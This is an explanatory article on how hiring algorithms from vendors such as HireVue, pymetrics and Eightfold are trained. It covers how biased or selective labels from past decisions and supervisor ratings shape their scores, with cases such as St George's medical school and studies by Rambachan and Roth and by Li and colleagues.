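To see what a model has learned, HireVue deletes phrases from an answer and checks how the score changes. In the adaptability model, "handle change very easily" had a large effect. This is partly reassuring because the phrase is relevant, but it also suggests that candidates may gain by describing themselves in the right terms.

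Pooling the ratings largely solves the problem of small samples. For most competencies, Leutner and colleagues report between about 1,400 and 2,800 answers in the development data, far more than the 50 incumbents in a typical pymetrics model. But the label is now a rating of an answer, which is further removed from performance on the job. The model's scores have an average correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, so the two share roughly half of their variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48). That figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because HireVue re-scored or removed answers on which its raters strongly disagreed, and those are presumably the hardest to score.

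HireVue's cognitive games use another label: scores on traditional cognitive tests. Several hundred volunteers played the games and took the tests, and the company fitted a model that predicts the test scores from the play. Any group differences in the traditional test scores can carry over into the game scores, although HireVue adjusts its game models to reduce them.

The client's own employees play a much smaller role in these pre-built models. The client mainly helps decide which competencies matter for the job and how much each should count, and software now does part of this too. HireVue (2025) describes an Assessment Builder that recommends what to test based on the client's job description, expert surveys and O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A client can still have a model tuned to its own hires' performance, but HireVue warns that this takes a large volume of data.

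The final number ranks the candidate against the other applicants for the same position. According to a HireVue help page, the bottom third appears in red by default, the middle third in yellow and the top third in green. A third of the applicants will therefore be red however good they are, and the same answers could be green for one job and red for another with stronger applicants. Customers often use these bands to advance or reject candidates automatically, according to the same page.

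When background noise, very short answers or a very strong accent makes the transcript unusable, the software does not score the interview and flags it for a person to review. Kahn reported that an outside audit HireVue commissioned found that minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, so their interviews were disproportionately likely to be flagged.

### Resume matching at Eightfold and HiredScore

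Resume matching requires the least from applicants, who only have to apply. Eightfold, an American recruiting software company, sells a model called Match Score that rates how well a resume fits a position on a scale from 1 to 5. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four Eightfold employees, describes how it works. Software first removes the name, location and contact details, then sorts the rest of the resume into categories such as skills, experience and education. Match Score compares the result with the position. Eightfold did not give the model applicants' sex or race.

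The paper gives less detail about where the scores come from. It describes the training as supervised learning on "hiring data" but doesn't specify how many employers supplied the data or whether the label was an interview, an offer or a hire. The authors tested a single model on many industries and roles, which suggests that Eightfold pools data from many clients instead of fitting a model to each.

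The test is better documented. Eightfold used roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, and counted a candidate as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Match Score achieved an AUC of 0.85, which means it scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 85% of the time. The best general-purpose language model Eightfold tried reached 0.77, but all the ones it tried are now old.

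The test measures how well Match Score predicts employers' decisions, so a model that had learned recruiters' prejudices could do just as well on it. The test may also be partly circular. If recruiters saw the Match Score before they chose whom to interview, the score helped produce the outcomes that Eightfold tested it against.

Anzenberg and colleagues also report a lowest impact ratio of 0.957 between racial groups, much better than the language models' results. But they counted everyone at or above the median score as selected, and about two-thirds of candidates in most racial groups passed. The ratio could be lower for an employer that interviews one applicant in twenty.

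HiredScore, which the personnel software company Workday bought in 2024, is a similar product. It reportedly grades applicants by how closely their resumes match the job requirements. A product that does this could use fixed rules, a general language model, or a model trained on past hires. Applicants have sued both Workday and Eightfold over their screening tools, and the lawsuits may reveal more than the companies have chosen to disclose.

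### The builds compared

| Build | Features | Label | Training population | Disclosed validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics games, 2020 | 64 measures of play in twelve games | Being one of the client's chosen top performers | 50 to 100 incumbents and a sample from the vendor's database | Outside audit of adverse impact testing; results on the games' validity confidential |
| HireVue interviews, 2019 | Words, voice and facial movements | Job performance, such as sales or call times | The client's current workers, strong and weak | A claim to predict performance better than human evaluators; no independent audit yet |
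| HireVue interviews, 2025 | Transcript, as 768 numbers per answer | Trained raters' scores for each competency | Past candidates at many companies | Average correlation of 0.69 with raters; 0.25 to 0.49 with various job outcomes in the 2021 white paper |
| HireVue cognitive games | Levels won, lost and reached | Score on a traditional cognitive test | Several hundred volunteers | Correlation of 0.51 to 0.67 with a traditional test |
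| Eightfold Match Score, 2025 | Resume without personal details, and the position | "Hiring data"; in testing, an interview, offer or hire | Past applicants, apparently from many employers | AUC of 0.85 for employers' decisions |

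## What do past decisions and performance ratings record?

A model trained on past decisions or ratings learns to reproduce them, including their mistakes. A supervisor who rates every employee one point too low does not make the ratings less fair, because the ranking stays the same. But if the supervisor rates only the women one point too low, a model can learn to score women lower. This is an example of label bias, which occurs when the gap between the recorded outcome and the quality it stands for differs between groups.

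In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) trace the problem to two steps. An employer first chooses a target variable, the outcome it wants to predict, and divides its values into class labels such as "top performer" and "everyone else". People more or less agree on which emails are spam, but they can reasonably disagree about who is a good employee, so the employer may choose a bad target. Somebody then assigns each past case to a class, and that person may be prejudiced, so the labels can be unfair even if the target is good.

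A bad target can do harm even if every record is correct. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a company that defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and unreliable trains will make them late more often. The target then counts against them even if they do better work than their colleagues.

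Choosing a target at least forces an employer to state what it means by a "good" employee, which a manager who hires on instinct never has to write down. In his lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), Barocas argues that the process can make explicit the beliefs, values and goals behind a project, which gives people something definite to argue about.

### The labels in use

| Label | What it measures | What can distort it |
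|---|---|---|
| Hired or not | Whether the employer wanted the applicant, and sometimes whether the applicant accepted | Recruiters' preferences, the number of openings, the strength of the competition |
| Passed the interview | How the applicant came across to the interviewers | A liking for similar people, interview practice, accent |
| Supervisor's rating | One manager's opinion of an employee's work | Favoritism, leniency, little contact with the work itself |
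| Sales | Revenue credited to the employee | Territory, shift, product, customers' prejudices |
| Time in the job | How long the employee stayed | Pay, commuting distance, treatment by colleagues, offers from elsewhere |
| Top performer | Whom the client picked | Any flaw in the ratings or figures behind the pick, and where the client drew the line |

Employers make interview and hiring decisions before the applicant has done any work for them, so a model fitted to those decisions predicts recruiters' choices rather than job performance. The data also don't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

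Sales figures can be biased even though no manager's opinion goes into them. Suppose two salespeople each sell 10% more than is typical for their territory. One works in a rich district, where the typical figure is $1 million, and sells $1.1 million. The other works in a poor district, where the typical figure is $700,000, and sells $770,000. If the client counts anyone above $1 million as a top performer, only the first qualifies, although the two are equally good. If the company tends to give the poorer districts to one ethnic group, a model trained on those labels will reflect that practice. The client could fix this by dividing each person's sales by the typical figure for the territory, if it has kept those records.

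### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented early case of a program copying biased decisions comes from student admissions. In the 1970s St George's, a medical school in London, received at least 2,000 applications a year, and its assessors rejected about three-quarters of them without an interview. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, wanted to save time and make the decisions more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote a program to mimic them. He used the panel's decisions as the label and adjusted the program until its results matched them, doing by hand the fitting that a computer now does.

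In 1979 the program and the assessors both scored that year's applicants, and their scores agreed 90% to 95% of the time. Administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening.

A few years later, staff worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants reviewed the program and noticed that it weighed names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and had only a marginal effect. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated discrimination. In February 1988 the commission reported that the program used names and birthplaces to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name alone, and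 women lost three points on average.

The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. In *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a British Medical Journal editorial, Lowry and Macpherson wrote that as many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. They stressed that the program had added no prejudice of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

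The program's high rate of agreement with the panel would be weak evidence of fairness even if the panel had been unprejudiced. If 60 of 2,000 applicants wrongly lose their interviews and 60 others take their places, only 120 decisions change, or 6%. The program could therefore have agreed with a perfectly fair panel 94% of the time while turning away 60 people a year because of their names or sex.

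The makeup of the student body did not reveal the bias either. About 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains that many of the applicants whom the program marked down did well in their exams and got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places. Of the non-Caucasian students, 37% entered that way, compared with 11% of the Caucasians. The exam results measured applicants' quality independently of the panel, and they contradicted its judgment.

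St George's scrapped the program and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The commission criticized staff for not knowing what the program contained, and recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin so schools could monitor their decisions. As IEEE Spectrum points out, discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and St George's was caught because it had written its bias into a program that investigators could read. A modern vendor would not use race or sex as a feature, but a model can still learn the preference from the label, as Amazon found with an experimental resume tool in the 2010s.

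### How a modest bias can exclude a whole group

A model can turn a moderate bias in the ratings into total exclusion. Suppose a client employs 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 in each group are good workers. Supervisors give high ratings to 90% of the good workers in A, 70% of those in B, and none of the weak workers in either group. The records then show 45 high ratings in group A and 35 in group B.

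The vendor's features indicate how good each person is and, through proxies, which group they belong to. The model that fits the ratings best therefore gives a good worker from A a score of 0.90, a good worker from B a score of 0.70, and a weak worker from either group a score of 0. Suppose 200 new people with the same make-up apply for 50 places. The 50 good applicants from A all rank above the 50 from B and take every place. Supervisors rated B's workers highly 78% as often as A's (35/45), but the model's impact ratio is zero.

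Testing the model on employees left out of its training data would not reveal the error, because the same supervisors rated those employees with the same bias. The table compares the model's picks from a test set of 200 employees with those of a fair model, which uses only quality and chooses at random among equally good people.

| Model | Picked from A | Picked from B | Good workers among the 50 | Highly rated among the 50 |
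|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses quality and group | 50 | 0 | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Uses quality only | 25 | 25 | 50 | 40 (80%) |

Both models pick 50 good workers, but the biased one appears ten percentage points more accurate because it also predicts which workers the supervisors will underrate. A vendor that selects on accuracy will therefore choose the biased model. Adding data on another 10,000 employees with the same supervisors would only make the vendor more certain of the 0.90 and 0.70 figures. The client would not notice anything wrong after hiring, because everyone the model picked is good at the job.

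Comparing selection rates would reveal the disparity without any ratings, but would not explain it. Fair supervisors would also have given 45 high ratings in group A and 35 in group B if those were the numbers of good workers in each group. To tell biased ratings from a real difference in performance, the client needs a measure of the work that does not come from the same supervisors, just as the exam results at St George's did not come from the panel.

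The disparity also depends on the number of places. With 75 places, the model selects 50 people from A and 25 from B, an impact ratio of 0.5. With 100 places, it selects every good applicant from both groups, so the disparity disappears. Real features measure quality much less exactly than those in this example, so an exceptional applicant from B would often outscore an ordinary one from A. The bias would then act like a deduction from every B applicant's score, much like the 15 points at St George's.

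### How well supervisors agree

Supervisors' ratings are the most common measure of job performance in research, and psychologists test their reliability by having two supervisors rate the same employees. The 1996 meta-analysis *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* estimated the correlation between the two ratings at 0.52, which was long the usual figure. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples with a method that stops a few large studies from dominating, and estimated the correlation at 0.65. Agreement was lower for managers (0.57) than for other employees (0.68), perhaps because a manager's work is harder to observe.

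If two supervisors' ratings of the same staff correlate at 0.65 and follow bell curves, only about 53% of the employees one supervisor puts in the top fifth will also be in the other's top fifth. A client that picks 50 top performers, enough for a pymetrics model, out of 250 employees might have picked 23 or 24 different people if another supervisor had done the rating. A client's own records may be even less reliable, because managers tend to agree less when a rating affects pay or promotion than when they rate for a study.

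Disagreement of this kind is not necessarily label bias. If the errors are random and equally large for every group, they make the pattern harder to detect, but a vendor with data on enough employees can average them out. Averaging does not remove a prejudice that supervisors share. Two supervisors who both underrate women can still agree with each other, so high reliability is not evidence of fairness. Collecting several years of ratings from one supervisor does not solve the problem either, because the 1996 analysis found that supervisors agree with themselves more than with each other.

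The review process can also distort ratings. In many companies, managers see an employee's self-evaluation before they decide on a rating. Harvard Kennedy School, summarizing a 2025 study by Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal, warns that managers may lean toward the scores employees give themselves. Employees who are modest about their work could then get lower ratings, and so could any group in which modesty is more common.

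### Racial gaps in performance measures

American research on ratings and race mostly compares Black and white employees and expresses the gap as d, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. McKay and McDaniel's *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (2006), the largest meta-analysis of its time, found a d of 0.27 in favor of white employees across all kinds of performance measures. Earlier meta-analyses had found values from 0.24 to 0.39.

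With a gap of 0.27 standard deviations, the two groups overlap heavily. The average white employee scores higher than about 61% of Black employees, compared with 50% if the groups were equal. But vendors often need a yes-or-no label, and a cut-off magnifies the difference. If 20% of white employees score high enough to count as top performers, only about 13% of Black employees will, assuming bell curves of the same width. The ratio of those rates is 0.67, so the training labels would fall below the four-fifths threshold before any model was fitted to them.

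The gap at a single employer can be much wider. *Racial Disparities in Performance Evaluations at The New York Times*, an analysis of company data by journalists in the NewsGuild of New York, found that being Black cut an employee's chances of a high score by nearly 50% in 2021, and being Hispanic cut the odds by about 60%. None of the roughly 50 people who received the top rating in 2020 was Black. The union was criticizing the employer, and the figures do not establish why the ratings differed. But a vendor that trained a model on these ratings would have had almost no Black top performers in its data.

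The best evidence that raters' prejudice affects ratings comes from studies that recorded the rater's race. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) found that white raters scored white employees higher than Black employees by 0.37 standard deviations, and that Black raters scored Black employees higher by 0.45. The effect was more likely in real workplaces where few of the staff were Black. If ratings reflected only the quality of the work, the rater's race should not matter. But the result for Black raters rests on 14 studies, compared with 74 for white raters, and in most studies the two groups probably did not rate the same people. The findings suggest that some ratings were biased, but they do not establish whose or by how much.

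### Prejudice, unequal conditions or real differences?

A gap in ratings may also reflect a real difference in job performance. If supervisors' prejudice were the main cause, the gap should shrink when the employer counts output or absences instead of relying on supervisors' opinions. Three meta-analyses have tested this, and their results conflict. The table gives the standardized difference (d), with positive values favoring white employees.

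| Meta-analysis | Measure | Objective records or tests | Supervisors' judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, 1986 | All measures | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Chung-Yan and Cronshaw, 2002 | All measures | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Roth and colleagues, 2003 | Quantity of work | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Roth and colleagues, 2003 | Quality of work | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Roth and colleagues, 2003 | Absenteeism | 0.23 | 0.13 |
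| Roth and colleagues, 2003 | Job knowledge | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman's *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* had the cleanest design, because each of its 53 samples included both objective measures and ratings for the same employees. It found almost no overall difference between the racial gaps in the two kinds of measure. Chung-Yan and Cronshaw found larger gaps in ratings than in objective measures, which is the pattern that prejudice would produce. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko's *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance* (2003) found that the gaps in objective measures were as large as those in ratings or larger. Some of its comparisons use little data, though. The objective figure for quantity of work comes from three studies with 774 employees in all.

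These results count against the view that prejudice explains most of the gap in ratings, but they do not rule it out. McKay and McDaniel note that some raters may mark Black employees down because of negative stereotypes, while others may mark them up to avoid legal trouble, and these errors could partly cancel in an average. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, a review of 25 studies, found that ratings followed measured performance more closely for Black employees than for white ones. The same rating can therefore mean somewhat different things for the two groups, even where the averages match.

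A gap on an objective measure still needs an explanation. McKay and McDaniel found the largest gaps on measures that depend heavily on cognitive ability, such as tests of job knowledge. They also describe a 1991 study by Waldman and Avolio in which racial differences in ratings largely disappeared after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, education and job experience. That result is consistent with a real difference in performance, but people get their education and experience under unequal conditions. An employer can add to the inequality by giving one group less training, worse shifts or poorer sales territories.

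Each cause calls for a different response from the vendor. If supervisors are prejudiced, the vendor needs a label that does not depend on them. If conditions at work are unequal, objective records will not help unless the vendor adjusts them for those conditions. A model fitted to unadjusted records may still predict correctly, as long as the company keeps treating new employees as it treated the old ones. If the difference in performance is real and the conditions were equal, the label is sound, although the model may still have adverse impact that the employer has to justify. A vendor cannot determine which of these applies to its client from averages across hundreds of studies.

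### Ratings of women's potential

In *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue (2022) could compare ratings with later outcomes for 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Supervisors rated each employee's performance and potential as low, medium or high on a "Nine Box" grid. Performance meant past achievements, such as meeting sales targets. Potential was a forecast of what the employee could contribute, which left more to the supervisor's judgment.

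Women were 7.4% more likely than men to earn the top performance rating, but 28% less likely to earn the top potential rating. They were also 13% less likely to be promoted, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for up to half of the promotion gap.

To test whether the supervisors' forecasts were right, the researchers compared men and women who had received the same ratings for both performance and potential. The women got higher performance ratings at their next evaluation, whether or not they had changed jobs, and were less likely to leave the company. Their supervisors still gave them lower potential ratings the following year. Among employees who had only just qualified for promotion, women also performed better afterwards than men, which suggests that the company held women to a higher standard.

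Later performance ratings are opinions too, but Benson and colleagues think it unlikely that supervisors inflated women's ratings to keep up their morale, because employees never saw their Nine Box ratings. A high performance rating also improved women's chances of promotion about as much as men's, which would be odd if everybody knew that women's ratings were inflated. And among sales workers with detailed records, women outsold men. The study is stronger evidence of label bias than a gap in average ratings because it compares a forecast with the outcome, though it comes from one company.

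In the summary published with their data in December 2025, Benson and colleagues attribute the gap partly to stereotypes about leadership and partly to strategic retention. Men were more likely to quit when the company passed them over, and supervisors appear to have given higher potential ratings to people they were afraid of losing. A vendor that used "high potential" as its label would therefore train its model partly on who was likely to quit.

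### Changing only the target

The same retailer illustrates how much depends on the choice of label. The employees and the period are the same in every row below.

| Possible label | How women compare with men |
|---|---|
| Top performance rating | 7.4% more likely |
| Top potential rating | 28% less likely |
| Promoted | 13% less likely |
| Stayed at the company | More likely |

A vendor could use these records to build a model that tends to favor women or one that tends to favor men. Either way, the vendor could truthfully tell the client that the model had learned from the company's most successful people.

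Simulations by Benson and colleagues suggest that correcting a biased label can work better than dropping it. They tested two other ways of choosing whom to promote. When they ignored both potential ratings and gender, the gender gap in promotions nearly disappeared, but the people selected went on to perform worse on average because the potential ratings contained some useful information. When they instead raised the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings, the gap closed and predicted performance improved. An employer would struggle to copy the second method because it treats men and women differently, and managers who knew about the adjustment might lower women's ratings to offset it.

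*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) isolates the choice of target with an online simulator modeled on game-based hiring tests like those of pymetrics. The simulator uses real people's results on eleven cognitive tests, grouped into memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and restraint. The user decides how much each trait matters in a good employee. The software calculates everyone's weighted score, draws 100 "good employees" at random from the top 15%, and trains a support vector machine to find similar people. The user then repeats this with different weights, and the software compares the two models.

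The people selected under the two definitions often differed greatly in sex, age, education and nationality. In one example, the median score of American candidates rose from about 0.57 to 0.63 when the definition changed. The simulator is a teaching tool that lets users pick extreme weights, so its results don't show how large the effect would be for a typical employer. Real clients rarely assign weights to traits. They usually name employees they consider good, which implies a weighting without stating it.

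Even the rating scale can change the label. HR Dive reported on research on a service that switched its customers' ratings of contractors from a five-point scale to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Under the five-point system, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned. After the switch, the racial gap in top marks nearly disappeared, and among workers who joined later, earnings for the same job did not differ by race. The researchers found a similar reduction in online experiments with invented scenarios, among participants with subtle racial bias. With only two options, a customer with a mild prejudice can no longer take off one star. But a vendor also has less to learn from, because adequate and outstanding work both get a thumbs-up.

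## What can a model learn about people who were never hired?

Even if every supervisor rated fairly, an employer's performance records would cover only the applicants it hired. Researchers call such data selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them.

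An employer wants a model to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with features X will do the job well. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that records with selective labels only yield P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance for applicants whom a person had already picked (D = 1).

### Why more records of the same kind don't help

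Suppose a company only hires people with at least three years' experience. Of those with three years, 60% do well, and the figure rises by five percentage points with each further year. A model that extends this trend backwards predicts 45% for an applicant with no experience. The true figure could be 30% or 60%, and the company's records would be the same. Data on another 10,000 experienced employees would make the estimated trend more precise, but wouldn't show how well beginners do.

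The standard statistical correction is to reweight the data. If the company hired one in ten applicants of a certain type, the analyst counts each of those hires ten times, so that they also represent the applicants it rejected. This fails for a type the company never hires, because there are no hires to count. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such gaps are normal with selective labels, because the decision-makers were themselves trying to predict the outcome and consistently rejected some types.

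Reweighting also fails if the one person hired differs from the other nine in a way the data don't record. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues note in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that people who make hiring decisions often know things that no dataset records, such as how an interview went. If the company hired that one person because of a brilliant interview, that person's later performance is a poor guide to how the others would have done.

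De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Where experts almost always reject a type of case, the analyst can assume they are right and record those cases as failures. That may be reasonable when the experts are good at their job, but if all the recruiters share a prejudice against some applicants, the method would record those applicants as failures. The researchers left that situation to future work.

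### How a biased manager can produce a lenient model

One might expect a model trained on a prejudiced manager's hires to be prejudiced too. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, prove that under certain conditions the opposite happens. Their argument, applied to hiring, has four steps:

1. The manager sees each applicant's resume and interview, but the data only contain the resume.
2. The manager hires anyone whose expected performance clears a bar, and sets a higher bar for Black applicants.
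3. Fewer Black applicants get in, but those who do have interviewed better than white hires with the same resume.
4. A model trained on how well the hires perform therefore finds that, for any given resume, Black employees do better. It gives Black applicants higher scores.

In symbols, the model's prediction for a group is

E[Y | X, hired] = E[Y | X] + E[U | U ≥ T]

The first term is the average performance of everyone with that resume. U is how far above or below that average the manager rates one applicant after the interview, and T is the smallest U at which the manager will hire them. A manager who holds a group to a higher standard raises T for its members, which raises the second term. The more prejudiced the manager is against a group, the more the model favors it, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

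What a model learns depends on the label it is trained to predict. Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B all have the same resume, and in each group the chances of doing the job well are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The manager learns each person's chance in the interview, then hires everyone above 50% from group A but only those above 70% from group B.

| Label | Training data | Score for A | Score for B | Effect of the manager's bias |
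|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the job well | The 80 people hired | 0.75 | 0.85 | Reversed |
| Hired | All 200 applicants | 0.50 | 0.30 | Inherited |
| Hired and did the job well | All 200, with everyone rejected counted as a failure | 0.375 | 0.255 | Inherited |

With the same manager and applicants, the model ranks either B or A higher, depending on what the vendor trains it to predict. Li and colleagues describe the second and third labels as common ways to train screening models, so inheriting bias may well be the more common outcome.

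The model is still unfair despite the reversal. In this example the groups are equally good, so the correct score is 0.50 for both. The first model overrates both groups, but overrates B more. An employer that used it would prefer applicants from B to equally good ones from A. If the manager had instead set a lower bar for B, the model would score B's applicants below A's.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with records of New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. They deleted some searches to imitate officers with varying degrees of bias against Black pedestrians. Biased officers search more Black people on weaker grounds, so a smaller share of those searches find anything. As the simulated bias grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while a model that predicted whether officers would search someone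 placed more of them there. The simulation supports the theory, but it isn't evidence of how hiring managers behave because the researchers added the bias themselves.

### When the reversal fails

In the first row of the table, the employer measures performance without bias. Suppose instead that supervisors give high ratings to 90% of the good workers in A and 70% of those in B, as in the earlier example of biased ratings. The model's scores become 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 for A and 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595 for B, so B again scores lower than A.

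The reversal also requires the manager to know something relevant that isn't in the data. If a recruiter decides from the resume alone, a higher bar for B only removes B's weaker resumes from the data. People hired from B then perform no better than people hired from A with the same resume, so no reversal occurs.

The result also depends on the kind of prejudice. Rambachan and Roth assume a manager who judges everyone equally well but demands more of one group. Random errors in the manager's judgment do not overturn the result, provided they are unrelated to the applicant's quality and follow a fairly ordinary distribution. But if the manager could judge applicants from A and could not judge those from B at all, the hires from B would be a random sample of B's applicants. Only 50% of them would do well, compared with 75% of the hires from A, and the model would score B lower.

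Finally, the model must be able to tell the groups apart, directly or through proxies. Otherwise, a change in the manager's bias can move the gap between the groups' average scores in either direction. The theorem also assumes that the manager hires at least some people from each group, and that there is unlimited data, so chance plays no role. If the records included only three Black employees, chance would matter more than any of these factors.

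### Interviewing people to learn about them

An employer can fill the gap in its records by giving a chance to some people it knows little about. Li and colleagues tested this idea with 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their resumes, and only one in ten interviews led to a hire.

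The researchers trained two models on the 2,617 people the company had interviewed before 2018, then let each model choose whom to interview from the 39,947 later applicants. The features included education, work history, location, race and sex. The label was whether an interviewed applicant received an offer and accepted it.

The first was an ordinary supervised model, a logit LASSO, which is a regression that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, with a penalty that shrinks the weights and sets many to zero. In the initial data, it ranked a successful interviewee above an unsuccessful one 64% of the time. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the outcomes of those it had picked to the training data and refitted the model.

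The exploring model started from the same prediction and added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B

B is larger for applicants whose features are far from the average in the training data, especially when those features rarely vary in that data. Statisticians call this method an upper confidence bound because it ranks people by the highest estimate that the data reasonably allow.

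A simplified case with two types of applicant shows how the bonus works. The company has interviewed 400 people of the common type and hired 40, a rate of 10%. It has interviewed 25 of the rare type and hired 2, a rate of 8%. The standard errors, which measure how far each rate might be off by chance, are

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015 and √(0.08 × 0.92 / 25) = 0.054

A supervised model ranks the common type higher because its estimated rate is 10%, compared with 8% for the rare type. The exploring model adds 1.96 standard errors to each estimate, which gives 0.10 + 1.96 × 0.015 = 0.129 for the common type and 0.08 + 1.96 × 0.054 = 0.186 for the rare type, so it selects the rare type for an interview.

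The bonus shrinks as results come in. If the rare type's rate stays at 8%, its upper bound falls below 0.129 after about 116 interviews in total, and the model goes back to selecting the common type. The company will have made about two fewer hires because of those 91 extra interviews. But if the true rate is 15%, the company makes five more hires per 100 interviews from then on, and a supervised model might never have detected that higher rate.

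The table compares the recruiters' actual choices with those of the two models, each limited to the same number of interviews.

| | All applicants | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hires per 100 interviews | n/a | 10 | 32 (estimated) | 27 (estimated) |

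The supervised model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled that share. Both models appeared to choose people the company was much more likely to hire.

None of the three methods would satisfy the four-fifths rule. If Black and Hispanic applicants are counted as one group, their chance of an interview was about 60% of white applicants' chance when recruiters chose, and 22% when the supervised model chose. When the exploring model chose, Asian applicants' chance was 40% of Black and Hispanic applicants' chance. Exploration increased diversity at this company, but it is not designed to equalize selection rates.

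### Three ways to handle the missing outcomes

The models often picked people the recruiters had rejected, so nobody knows whether the company would have hired them. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the hiring rates in three ways.

The simplest method was to look only at people the company had interviewed. The researchers trained another model to imitate the recruiters and compared its ranking with the supervised model's. Among applicants whom only one of the two models ranked in the top half, the company had hired 17% of the supervised model's choices and 7% of the imitation model's. The comparison with the exploring model gave similar results. But this method could be unfair to the recruiters, because their main contribution might be to reject hopeless applicants before the interview.

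The second method, reweighting, produced the estimates of 32 and 27 hires per 100 interviews. It assumes that recruiters knew nothing relevant beyond the data. This is plausible here because recruiters never met applicants and saw mostly standardized information, although they did see the name of each applicant's university, while the data recorded only its type and rank. The method also requires that every type of applicant the models chose had some chance of an interview, and the researchers found that this was true.

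The third method relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data did not capture, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews. They did not, which supports the second method's main assumption. It also suggests that the conditions for bias reversal were missing at this company, since the recruiters' choices do not seem to have reflected useful information missing from the data.

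The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, whom only a lenient recruiter would interview. The company hired 8.5% of those with above-average scores from the supervised model, compared with 5.6% of those with below-average scores. For the exploring model, the figures were 8.5% and 6.3%. The published standard errors are large enough that chance could explain either gap. The effect on diversity was clearer for the supervised model. Only 4.5% of its high-scoring borderline applicants were Black or Hispanic, compared with 14% of its low-scoring ones.

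All three methods favor the models over this company's recruiters. But the claim that a model could triple the hiring rate comes from the second method alone, and the first suggests a smaller gain.

### Removing race and sex, or adding a quota

An employer that raised applicants' scores partly because of their race would risk a disparate treatment claim. Li and colleagues therefore also ran the exploring model without race, ethnicity or sex, though they kept features such as location that can act as proxies. The Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4% and close to the share among applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly.

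Removing race from the model raised the Asian share from 43% to 63% and lowered the white share from 33% to 23%. In the original model, being Asian reduced an applicant's bonus because it was the most common background in the data. Without race as a feature, less common degrees and jobs made many Asian applicants look unusual, so their bonuses grew. This effect is hard to foresee from the model's design.

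The researchers also tested a quota that made the supervised model choose interviewees in proportion to each group's share of applicants. The model's estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. They attribute this to timing, because the quota applied to every batch of 100 applicants. The model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic person from each batch, whether the batch contained several strong candidates or none.

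That explanation is incomplete. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 19% of those selected under the quota. Even if the company had hired none of them, hiring 32% of the other selected applicants would have kept the overall rate at 26%. Either the quota also led to worse choices among white and Asian applicants, or the estimate is unreliable. The test is therefore weak evidence against quotas in general.

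### Objections to the study

The most basic objection is that being hired reflects the company's own judgment, which interviewers based partly on "cultural fit". Li and colleagues accept this and present the results as improvements by the company's own standards. They had performance data for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period. In the small samples they could analyze, applicants favored by recruiters were less likely to earn a top rating later, while the models' scores had mostly weak positive links to ratings and promotions.

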